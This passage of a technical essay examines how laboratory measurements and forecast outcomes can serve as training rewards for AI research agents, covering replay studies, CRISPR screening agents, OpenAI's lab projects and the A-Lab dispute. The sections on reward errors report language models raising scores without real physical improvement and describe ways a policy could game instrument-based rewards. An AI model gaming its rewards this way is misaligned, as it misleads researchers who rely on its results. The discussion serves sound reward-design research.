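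A model can also learn to read diffraction patterns from samples whose composition is already known. A laboratory can mix 70 grams of one compound with 30 grams of another, record the pattern, and grade the model's estimate of the proportions against those weights. 机器之心 does not report whether Periodic did this, or whether it used reinforcement learning for Neon at all. Neon is therefore evidence that a company can build a better model from its own laboratory data, but not that rewards from experiments can teach a model to choose good experiments, which is the more ambitious part of Periodic's plan.

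### Live experiments and replayed data

In a *live experiment*, the agent proposes an experiment and the laboratory then runs it, so nobody knows the result when the agent proposes it. With *replayed data*, a laboratory measured the results earlier, and a program gives them to the agent as if the laboratory had just run the experiment.

Replaying recorded experiments takes far less time than running them. A researcher can repeat the same campaign hundreds of times, compare ten agents on identical outcomes, or scramble the results to see whether an agent notices. Doing any of this with a real furnace would waste weeks of work.

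But replay restricts the agent to experiments that somebody has already done. In the powder example, if the records cover 910 and 940°C and the agent requests 925°C, the designer has to forbid the request, guess the result or leave it blank. A language model may also have read the paper with the results. It could then name the best recipe from memory and appear to have worked it out. Replay also leaves out practical problems such as spilled powder or a furnace that doesn't reach its set temperature.

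Published results are also flawed as training data because they leave out most failures. Fedus also complains that two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that a phrase like "we synthesised this material" can hide a huge number of choices. Periodic tries to record each experiment's hypothesis, procedure and result. It first asked its scientists to wear cameras, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

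### Training on recorded results

*SynReason* presents a method called Reinforcement Learning Experimental Feedback, which is replay because the feedback comes from recorded syntheses. The model receives the composition of a target material and produces a ranked list of precursor sets. For yttrium barium copper oxide, a good list would include the three powders in the example above. The method samples several lists for each target and computes group-relative advantages from how well each list agrees with syntheses chemists have carried out.

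After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed untrained models eight times its size, whether scored on its first suggestion alone or on its top several. The model's reasoning also became shorter as its answers improved. *SynReason* interprets this as a sign of more selective chemical reasoning, but a model that had only learned which precursors usually go with which elements might also use fewer words.

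A reward for matching old recipes gives little or no credit for a new one that works. If the records contained only the barium carbonate route, a proposal to start from barium peroxide would score badly, even though chemists can also make the superconductor from the peroxide. The method is useful for teaching a model what synthetic chemists already know, but the reward can't identify an improvement on that knowledge.

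In *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*, Lee, Roy and colleagues used a reward that depends on how well a reaction worked, not on whether it was the usual choice. They replayed existing measurements of the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which joins carbon to nitrogen and is common in drug chemistry. The data cover 15 starting compounds called aryl halides. Chemists had tested each one with almost every combination of four ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst and tune it), 22 additives and three bases, for a total of 3,955 reactions across all 15 compounds.

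The policy was a very small neural network that picks a ligand, then an additive, then a base. Lee and colleagues first trained it on 990 reactions that included only one ligand for each aryl halide, chosen without regard to yield. This imitates a field in which everyone uses the customary ligand. They then let the policy look up 2,000 yields from the whole catalogue. They set a target yield of 90%, and the reward was minus the distance between the measured yield and 90. A reaction that yielded 98% scored worse than one that yielded 91%, but most reactions fell well short of 90, so the reward mainly pushed yields upwards.

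| Way of choosing reactions | Average distance from a 90% yield (percentage points) | Chance of choosing a ligand missing from the first training set |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole catalogue | 57.1 | about 75% |
| Policy after the restricted training | 50.0 | 29% |
| Policy after 2,000 rewards | 29.9 | 70% |
| Best reaction for each aryl halide | 20.6 | – |

The rewarded policy in the table was trained with a method that compares attempts in pairs. Group-relative training with four attempts at a time gave almost the same result (29.8 and 71%). The reward did not favour unusual ligands, so the policy moved towards them because they gave better yields. The effect was much smaller when Lee and colleagues asked for ten different yields between 10% and 100%. The average error fell from 29.0 to about 24 points, and the chance of choosing an excluded ligand rose only from 4% to 7 or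 8%.

Memory can't explain these results, because the network started from random weights and had no earlier training on chemistry. The experiment also clearly shows that measured yields can overturn a habit that a model picked up from its training data. It doesn't show that the policy reduces the number of experiments needed, though. With 2,000 lookups for 15 aryl halides, the policy had about 133 for each, and each has at most 264 recipes. A chemist who ran a random half of those recipes would have an even chance of including the best one. Lee and colleagues also measured the policy on the same 15 aryl halides it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had learned anything that applies to others.

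Lee and colleagues ran a companion experiment on the layout of nuclear fuel rods, using a simulator instead of a laboratory. Every layout in the first training set had 16 rods containing a neutron absorber, and the rewarded policies discovered that layouts with 28 to 35 worked much better. When the researchers limited a plain random search to between 20 and 40 such rods, its best designs were as good as those of the trained policies. The trained policies hit the target more often, in about 20% of their designs against 5% for the random search. For someone who needs only one good design, most of the value lay in the discovery that layouts with more absorber rods work better.

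Dynamical Systems, a company that trains models for laboratory research, gave its policy the harder task of running whole experimental campaigns. The policy had to forecast how candidate reactions would turn out, spend a limited budget on experiments, revise its forecasts and decide how much to claim. The outcomes had already been recorded, so this too was replay. According to the model card on the hosting site FriendliAI, the company started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, and trained it in four stages. The policy first imitated valid actions, then received rewards for single updates in response to evidence, and then for campaigns of one or two experiments. In the last stage, the rewards depended on recorded outcomes that the policy couldn't see when it made its decisions.

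The benchmark scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect score would be zero. The trained policy scored −1.514. The same weights scored −1.466 when given detailed instructions and access to records of similar reactions, with three forecasts averaged. If the logarithms are natural ones, the policy gave the true outcome a probability of roughly 22% in the first case and 23% in the second. The policy's choice of experiments improved the score by 0.009, which was within the noise, and the model card on FriendliAI says that the policy did not reliably carry new evidence into later forecasts. Of the 192 rows in the test, 58 had also appeared in training, which would tend to inflate the scores. Dynamical Systems deserves credit for publishing these details, but the results give little reason to think that its training taught the model to learn from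 experiments.

### Do frozen models use the results?

If a model ignores experimental results in its context, paying to connect it to a laboratory will not improve on its first guess. Earlier studies suggested that agents based on language models were not sensitive to experimental feedback. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, tested this again at Owkin, a biotechnology company.

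The study used Cell Painting, a technique in which biologists stain parts of cells with dyes, photograph them and use software to measure hundreds of features such as size and texture. The agent had to find genes that change a given feature when disturbed. One version of the agent received feedback after each round on which of its proposed genes were hits, and revised its hypotheses. The other relied only on the model's prior knowledge. Across 800 replicated runs, the version with feedback made 53.4% more discoveries per feature on average. If feedback had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

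An agent might improve over several rounds only because repeated prompting draws out more of its knowledge. To check this, Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the "hit" and "miss" labels in the results they gave the agent. The gain disappeared, and the agent found 13 fewer hits than with real labels, so it had been using the content of the results. They do not specify in their summary whether the results came from live experiments or were replayed from existing data. Replay seems more likely, since preparing fresh cells for 800 runs would have been a lot of work.

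The benefit of feedback depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, feedback added 0.8 hits, which could easily be chance. With its successor, Sonnet 4.6, the best strategy gained 11. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that learning from experimental feedback appears only above a certain level of capability. That would explain the earlier negative findings, but comparing two successive models gives little evidence of where that level lies. Part of the improvement may also come from a drop in invented gene names, from between 33% and 45% of the names Sonnet 4.5 proposed to between 3% and 9% for Sonnet 4.6. A laboratory can't test a gene that doesn't exist, so many of the older model's guesses gave it nothing to learn from.

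In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Genentech tested a wider range of models on recorded CRISPR screens. In such a screen, biologists disable genes in cells to find the ones that affect a trait such as drug resistance, which are called hits. The researchers assembled 1,389 of these screens and turned them into campaigns of ten rounds. In each round, the agent reads a description of the screen, names 100 genes and learns which were hits. By the end it has tested about 5% of the genes. The main score, enrichment, is the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random choice.

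Seeing results helped the frozen models only slightly here. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an enrichment of 4.71 when it saw the results and 4.38 when Edwards and colleagues withheld them. For GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Both models therefore kept over 90% of their score without seeing any results.

This is a much smaller benefit than the 53% at Owkin. The two studies used different models and different ways of counting, and their tasks differ in how much a model can rely on prior knowledge. Biologists have written a great deal about which genes affect drug resistance or immune signalling, and probably much less about which ones alter the texture of a stained cell. The models' training data may also include reports of some of the screens in the test, which date from after 2021. Either would make experimental results look less useful than they would be for a question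 that nobody has studied.

### Training a policy to adapt

Edwards and colleagues also trained their own policy, AssayFormer, a specialised neural network rather than a chatbot, on 1,349 of the old screens. It takes a screen's description and the results so far and scores every untested gene, and the 100 highest-scoring genes form the next batch. The researchers first gave it a numerical summary of which genes tend to be hits in the same screens, then trained it to predict hidden results, and finally applied reinforcement learning over full ten-round campaigns.

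The reward in the last stage was designed to address the weakness seen in the frozen models. A policy can find many hits without looking at any results, for example by always choosing genes that are common hits. So the reward counts only the hits beyond those that a reference policy finds without access to the results. If the reference finds 7 and the trained policy finds 11, the reward counts 4. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised AssayFormer's enrichment from 3.83 to 4.83, and a plain reward for enrichment worked less well.

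In one test screen, the hits were 169 genes that regulate an inflammatory signal. AssayFormer found 60 of them in 1,000 choices, while random choice would have found about 8. In the fourth round, it had results for the first 300 genes, including 24 hits. Its next batch contained 11 hits when it used those results and 7 when it did not.

The table gives averages over the 20 screens that Edwards and colleagues set aside for testing.

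| Who chooses the genes | Enrichment | Share of all hits found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.04 | 4.9% |
| The most frequent hits in earlier screens | 2.87 | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | 25.2% |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 27.7% |

On its own, the trained policy, AssayFormer, performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, with trivially higher enrichment but a smaller share of the hits found. Having Gemini choose the first three batches and AssayFormer the rest worked clearly better than using either kind of model alone. Gemini started well because of its broad knowledge of biology but then levelled off, while AssayFormer started poorly and kept improving as results came in. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 20 test screens, but the combination reached the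 same enrichment when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Gemini.

In the row for frequent hits, 99% of the chosen genes were ones that most cells can't live without. Disabling such a gene changes almost anything a biologist might measure, so it often counts as a hit without revealing much about the question. A hit is therefore only a proxy for an informative result, and a policy rewarded for hits could drift towards these genes. They made up 41% of the genes chosen by AssayFormer and 30% of those chosen by AssayFormer combined with Gemini, close to the 31% for Gemini alone.

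The same approach did much less for a language model. Edwards and colleagues first trained Qwen3.6-27B to imitate campaigns by the stronger GLM-5.1, which raised its enrichment from 2.65 to 3.56. Reinforcement learning on whole campaigns then raised it only to 3.69, still below GLM-5.1's 4.00.

AssayFormer's performance more than doubled as the number of training screens grew from one to 1,349, with no sign of levelling off. Making the network almost 40 times larger hardly helped. The model also did nearly as well (4.59 against 4.83) on types of screen excluded from its training. These results suggest that finished experiments are worth keeping as training material, even those on unrelated questions, provided that their records include the failures as well as the hits.

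### OpenAI's live projects

All of these training studies based their rewards on outcomes that existed before training began, so none shows that a model's weights can improve through experiments it has just proposed. OpenAI's work with two partners involved live experiments, but the company connected the laboratory to models it had already trained and gave those models the results to read.

In one project, OpenAI worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. In this process, biologists take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a liquid with DNA, salts and a source of energy. Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. The test protein glows green, so its brightness indicates how much the reaction has made.

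In the loop R&D World describes, GPT-5 analysed the data, formed hypotheses and sent experimental designs to the laboratory. Robots dispensed the liquids, kept the reactions at the right temperature, measured the fluorescence and sent the measurements back to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds.

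The joint paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier process, while the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. If the cost per gram is the cost of a litre of ingredients divided by the grams it produces, the extra protein alone would have cut it by 21%, so the ingredients must also have become about 24% cheaper per litre. GPT-5 evidently found ways both to raise the yield and to reduce the cost of the ingredients.

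People chose the process, the protein and the measure of success. People also have to stock such a laboratory with reagents and maintain its machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. One is that the headline figures concern a single protein, which is very easy to measure because it glows. Most proteins don't glow, and a recipe that suits one may not suit another. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. A conventional search program might have found much of it too with 36,000 reactions, but the headline figures compare the new recipe only with an older process.

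The other project had a vaguer goal. OpenAI worked with Molecule.one, a chemistry company whose system, Maria, combines an AI agent with an automated laboratory. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, team member sjastrzebski writes that the collaborators gave the system a highly open-ended research objective and let it work largely on its own. The system found that adding TEMPO, a well-known oxidising agent, raised the yield of Chan–Lam coupling with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds containing sulphur and nitrogen. Chemists use this reaction to make certain drugs, but it often works badly with these compounds.

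OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) calls the additive, TEMPO, surprising and reports that it helped with more than 80% of the starting materials tested. The project took three months from first idea to finished paper. Measured yields provided a way to rank the individual reactions, much as fluorescence did at Ginkgo. But no instrument could measure whether this reaction was worth improving, or whether TEMPO's effect was new and useful enough to publish.

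OpenAI describes the AI chemist as near-autonomous, but people also checked its work. The automated laboratory had run its reactions in microlitre volumes, far smaller than a chemist would normally use. R&D World reports that human chemists repeated representative reactions by hand at ordinary laboratory scale, with and without TEMPO, to confirm the improvement.

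## How a laboratory measurement can reward the wrong thing

In the powder example, the reward was a program's estimate of how much superconductor the furnace had produced, so it would include the program's mistakes. It also wouldn't reflect anything the instrument can't detect. X-rays scatter off electrons, for example, so two metals with nearly the same number of electrons look almost alike.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

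The A-Lab, the automated laboratory whose claims needed a correction, makes inorganic powders in Berkeley, California. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of continuous work. The team chose the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. They picked compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and that were missing from the main database of known inorganic crystals.

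A neural network identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The team gave it no measured patterns for the targets, and instead simulated patterns from the calculated structures. For each compound that might be in a powder, the network trained on 200 simulated patterns with realistic flaws, such as those caused by strained crystals and impurities. To read a real pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most frequent answer. Another program then estimated the share of each compound by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one. This program was trained by reinforcement learning to minimize the difference between the two patterns.

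If the target made up more than half of the powder by the laboratory's estimate, the laboratory stopped looking for better recipes. Otherwise, an algorithm proposed another recipe. The estimate determined what the laboratory did next, although it wasn't used to train a policy.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis within days and then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reviewed all the claimed products, including two that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. It found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 that the Berkeley team had classed as full successes.

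| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of metals, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common error concerns disorder. In many real compounds, similar metals share the same positions in the crystal at random, but structures in the Materials Project give each metal its own positions. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement, which would produce an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern had no peak there. The crystal's repeat distance was 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide (4.214) to that of nickel oxide (4.172). A random mixture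 of three parts magnesium to one part nickel would have that spacing, and chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

The X-ray pattern could not have distinguished the predicted compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen from a known disordered one. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so the two compounds have nearly identical patterns.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. Some of their identifications may be wrong, but their main criticism does not depend on them, because anyone who reports a new compound has to rule out the known ones first. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software did not account for metals mixing, so it classified a change in composition as a new compound.

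Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data and argued that the laboratory had made the compounds it reported. He agreed that a human could analyse the patterns better, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team corrected the article in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, they explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They had also re-analysed the patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four undecided because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected article therefore reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, and its title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

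The corrected article counts a target as made even if its metals are partly disordered. By that standard, the mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides is a success, but Leeman and colleagues consider it a known material. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as success, which an environment designer would have to decide before training starts. A policy rewarded whenever the software detects the target could earn full reward for remaking known alloys. The correction also came more than two years after the original article, too late for a training run that had used the original verdicts.

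### How the A-Lab reads its powders now

The laboratory has since replaced its analysis software. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches through combinations of known compounds and reports every combination that fits the pattern well. If a chemist hopes to have made a new mixed crystal, Dara also tests whether a blend of ordinary ones would fit the data equally well. On 20 products of real reactions in the A-Lab, Dara's top answer accounted for every peak in 15, compared with 16 for a human expert who could see Dara's suggestions and 7 for a widely used commercial program. An unexplained peak proves that something is missing from an answer, but an answer that accounts for every peak can still be wrong, as the tin and antimony example shows.

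People still check the results. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) tested an old rule of thumb that powders start to react at about two thirds of the lowest melting point among them. The A-Lab's robots heated all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 common ingredients. Dara analysed the patterns, and human experts checked each analysis and redid by hand any they disagreed with. Only 25% of the pairs formed a product containing material from both ingredients.

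That percentage leaves out 35 samples, most of which had melted or fused, so the robots couldn't recover them as powder. If all 35 had reacted, the share would be 28%. The difference is small here, but how the designer scores such samples could strongly affect what a policy learns. If they count as failures, the policy will avoid conditions in which powders melt, even when those are the conditions in which they react.

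### The luckiest of many readings

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 worthless candidates, each with a true value of 0. It measures each one once, with a bell-shaped random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest reading will be about 2.5 on average, purely by luck. With more candidates, that average would be even higher.

| Worthless candidates, each measured once | Best reading, on average |
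|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 25,600 | 4.1 |

If the laboratory measures the winner four more times, the average of the new readings has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (1 divided by the square root of 4). The laboratory has to leave out the first reading, because the worthless winner would still score about 0.5 if all five were averaged.

Real candidates usually differ somewhat in quality. If their true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 100 readings will be about 2.8, and the candidate that produced it will have a true value of about 0.56 on average. Picking that candidate is better than picking at random, but its reading is about five times its true value.

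How much this harms a policy depends on the training method. With ordinary group-relative advantages, the top scorer among 100 worthless candidates gets an advantage of about +2.5, so the policy becomes more likely to propose similar ones. A different candidate gets lucky in the next round, and the updates cancel out on average. The policy therefore drifts randomly rather than toward any particular mistake, though it may lose good ideas.

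As with faulty scorers, the harm is greater if the method favours the highest scores. Under Yuksekgonul and colleagues' exponential formula, with β = 2, the same lucky reading gets an advantage of roughly +20, and another candidate will need a reading above 2.5 to replace the lucky one as the best so far.

Repeating only the winner adds just four measurements to the original 100. Suppose the laboratory accepts the winner only if the new readings average more than 1. A worthless candidate then passes about 2% of the time, and a candidate truly worth 2 passes about 98% of the time.

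Using the repeats as a reward is harder. If the winner's score drops from 2.5 to around 0 while the other 99 candidates keep their first readings, the runner-up, with about 2.1, takes first place through luck alone. The laboratory could instead repeat each of the top ten four times and give the others a neutral score, for a total of 140 measurements. Repeating all 100 four times would bring the total to 500.

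The A-Lab's first campaign tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that rate, repeating one successful recipe four times for each of the 40 reported compounds would have taken about 8 more days, and repeating every recipe four times would have taken 68. Neither would have resolved the dispute over whether the compounds were new, because the same software would have misinterpreted the same diffraction pattern each time.

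### Errors that survive repetition

In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, a survey of automated laboratories, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that instruments drift, reagents vary between lots, and procedures introduce systematic effects. Such errors can affect a whole batch in the same way. In the chemical recipe example from the first section, proposals A to D had true gains of 2, 0, −1 and 3. Suppose the laboratory runs A and D in one reactor and B and C in another, and the second reactor adds 4 points to every result. The readings for A to D are now 2, 4, 3 and 3, and the advantages are −1, +1, 0 and 0. Training pushes the policy towards B, which had no true gain, and away from A. If all four had shared a reactor, the extra points would not have changed the advantages.

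Drift distorts comparisons between measurements taken at different times. If a sensor reads 1% higher each week, a proposal tested in week ten will score higher than an equally good one tested in week one, and a method that keeps track of its best results will record progress that did not happen.

Sometimes the instrument works correctly but measures the wrong property. Glass has no regular layers of atoms, so it produces no sharp X-ray peaks, and Dara scales the compounds it recognises so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a powder is 49% superconductor, 11% other crystals and 40% glass. Dara will report 82% superconductor, because the superconductor makes up 49 of the 60 parts that are crystalline. A policy rewarded for this number could raise it by melting impurities into glass. Szymanski and colleagues report that melting left one of their targets, a molybdenum phosphate, without crystalline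 order.

Without controls, a laboratory may also credit a proposal with a change that would have happened anyway. In 38% of the pairs that Walters and colleagues could analyse, an ingredient had changed on its own, for example by decomposing or taking up oxygen, but had not combined with its partner. A laboratory that rewarded any change after heating would have rewarded 63% of the pairs, although only 25% had reacted with each other. Heating each ingredient alone at the same temperature would show whether it changes without its partner.

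### Scores that rise without physical improvement

In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent improves its score without improving the experiment. They gave language models three optical tasks: shaping a laser beam, measuring a surface from light patterns projected onto it, and reconstructing the phase of light waves from interference fringes. The models used simulated instruments, so Xu and colleagues knew the true answers and could hide them from the models.

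In one condition, the models saw only a performance score after each step. In the other, they also saw *residuals*, which measure how far the observations depart from particular physical conditions. A residual for the laser beam could reveal light outside the intended region, while residuals for the fringes measured how well the recorded pattern agreed with the physical model used to interpret it. The table gives the share of decisions after which the score rose but the hidden measure of performance did not.

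| Instruction to the model | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Give priority to raising the score immediately | 39.0% | 1.9% |

With the score alone, the models could raise their score on the laser task while light spilled outside the target, because the score didn't fully count that light. On the surface task, they could cover more of the object without increasing the number of valid depth measurements. In a larger test, models with residuals reached the target and stayed there on 75.8% of problems, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies.

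The models' weights were frozen, so the study doesn't show what happens when training rewards these scores. The instruction to raise the score immediately is closer to what reinforcement learning does, which makes 39% the more worrying figure. Training also needs a single number for each attempt. Xu and colleagues combined all the residuals into one number and showed it to the models alongside the score. This reduced false improvements from 39.5% to 11.6%, while showing the full set of residuals reduced them to 2.3%. A designer could therefore subtract the combined number from the reward and put the separate residuals in the model's context.

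Most of the benefit seems to come from the residuals rather than from the language model's reasoning about them. A fixed rule that chose steps from the same residuals used only 0.9 percentage points more of the experimental budget. But residuals cover only the conditions that somebody thought to check. At the A-Lab, a residual for fit quality would have exposed the 18 bad fits in the table above, but not the tin and antimony compound, because a known material could match its pattern.

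### Protecting the reward

Replication is most useful when the repeats share as little as possible with the original experiment. A laboratory can run them on another day, in another furnace and with another lot of reagents, and compute the reward only from the new readings. The agent should not be able to influence these choices, or it may learn which furnace makes its proposals look better than they are.

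The same applies to controls. The A-Lab's furnaces hold eight samples each, so the designer could reserve one place in every batch for a standard recipe and another for an unheated or single-ingredient comparison, which would use a quarter of the capacity. In the example with two reactors, running a standard recipe in each would reveal the 4-point difference, and the designer could subtract it. If the policy could choose the standard, it could pick a poor one to make its own proposals look good. Designers can also test the checking procedure. In a validation test, Xu and colleagues included three strategies that were meant to fail, and the test rejected all three.

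A different kind of measurement can expose errors that the original instrument repeats every time. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring a new material's chemical composition as well as its structure, and several chemical societies require this. A common method is to hit the sample with electrons and identify the elements from the X-rays they emit. But the result is an average over the whole powder, which can mislead if the powder is a mixture. Measuring composition also wouldn't have helped with Mg₃NiO₄, where the composition was right but the arrangement of the metals was wrong. The designer has to choose a method for which the competing explanations predict different results, and Dara's list of explanations is a good place to start.

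Finally, a designer can reward correct negative results, so that the policy has less to gain from a false positive. Walters and colleagues used both failed and successful reactions to estimate the temperature at which powders start to react. If two powders don't react at 600°C, that temperature is probably higher, and a success at 800°C sets an upper limit. They trained a statistical model on such limits from their own and published experiments. On 26 reactions with known starting temperatures, its average error was 88°C, compared with 131°C for the old rule of thumb. With only the A-Lab's results, three quarters of which were negative, the error was 180°C, so failures were not enough by themselves.

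A negative result can also be wrong. The A-Lab held its samples at the top temperature for only an hour, and a slow reaction might need longer, so the laboratory would have to check some negatives before rewarding them. Even correct negatives can be too easy to predict. Only 11% of the pairs that Walters and colleagues heated to between 200 and 300°C reacted, so a policy rewarded for every correct prediction of "no reaction" could stay in that range and be right 89% of the time. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on how uncertain the outcome was before the experiment.

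## Rewarding accurate predictions and informative experiments

A forecast about an experiment is easy to grade once the result is in. Suppose an agent gives a new recipe a 70% chance of producing a powder that is at least half superconductor. After the furnace has run, the designer can reward the agent for how well its forecast matched the result, whether or not the recipe worked. The designer can also reward the agent for proposing experiments that would reduce uncertainty, and can calculate that reward before anyone runs them.

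### Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

A *proper scoring rule* scores probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true chance, as far as the evidence reveals it. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so designers use minus the Brier score as the reward.

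If the true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who reports 1 scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.30. In general, if the true chance is q and the report is p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second term is zero only when p equals q.

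Squaring the difference is essential, as the last column of the table shows.

| Reported chance (true chance 0.7) | Average Brier score | Average difference without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without squaring, the best report is 1.0, so training would teach the policy to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule can fail if the training algorithm divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's does. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.85, and half the attempts in a group report 0.8 and half report 0.9. Both reports are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither. Before the division, an attempt that reported 0.9 has an advantage of +0.015 if the event happens and −0.085 if it doesn't, which average to zero because the event happens 85% of the time. After the division,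 the advantages are +1 and −1, which average to +0.7, so training pushes the policy towards 0.9.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) derived this distortion for questions with any number of outcomes, then tested it by training forecasters with and without the division. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and their scores worsened as training went on. The outcome the policy considered most likely was still right about as often as before, so a designer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

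### Training on questions that have since been answered

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so a developer can ask the model to forecast something that happened after that date and grade the forecast immediately, as with replayed laboratory data.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to make forecasts, with the negative Brier score as the reward. In a larger project, the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, reports the results on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.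 Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned a little about the events of those months during training.

Ye and colleagues kept the two periods apart. Their policy started from GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer released in July 2025. They trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The policy searched a store of news articles that contained nothing published after the date of the forecast. It made forecasts on several dates before each event, and each forecast earned its own reward. On the main test, the share of events for which its top answer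 was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, where spreading the probability evenly would have scored 0.771. (These scores add up the squared differences for all possible outcomes, so they can be as high as 2.)

Ye and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by giving its articles to other models and giving it the articles that the untrained model had found. Every model forecast slightly better with the trained policy's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained policy beat the untrained model by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and a smaller part came from finding better evidence. An agent in a laboratory would need both skills.

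A developer can also generate the questions automatically. Chandak, Goel and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, 2025). More than 40% of the questions chosen at an intermediate stage contained their own answer, and training on questions with such leaks made the model worse at forecasting. After Chandak and colleagues removed the leaks, training made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

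Their experiments also showed that a reward for calibration alone gives a policy little incentive to offer answers that are probably wrong. The policy gave an answer and a probability that it was right, and the reward was a version of the Brier score in which a probability of zero always earns zero. Under this rule, an answer with a chance c of being right earns c² on average if the policy states that probability honestly. A hunch with a 10% chance is therefore worth 0.01, hardly more than no answer. The policy answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. When Chandak and colleagues added a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the same hunch was worth 0.11 and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The added reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so stating it honestly still maximizes the expected reward. This matters for research because a new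 scientific hypothesis usually starts out as a hunch of this kind.

The model may also remember the answers to questions whose answers are already known, as with replayed data, so Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommend testing on questions that were still open during training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on known outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

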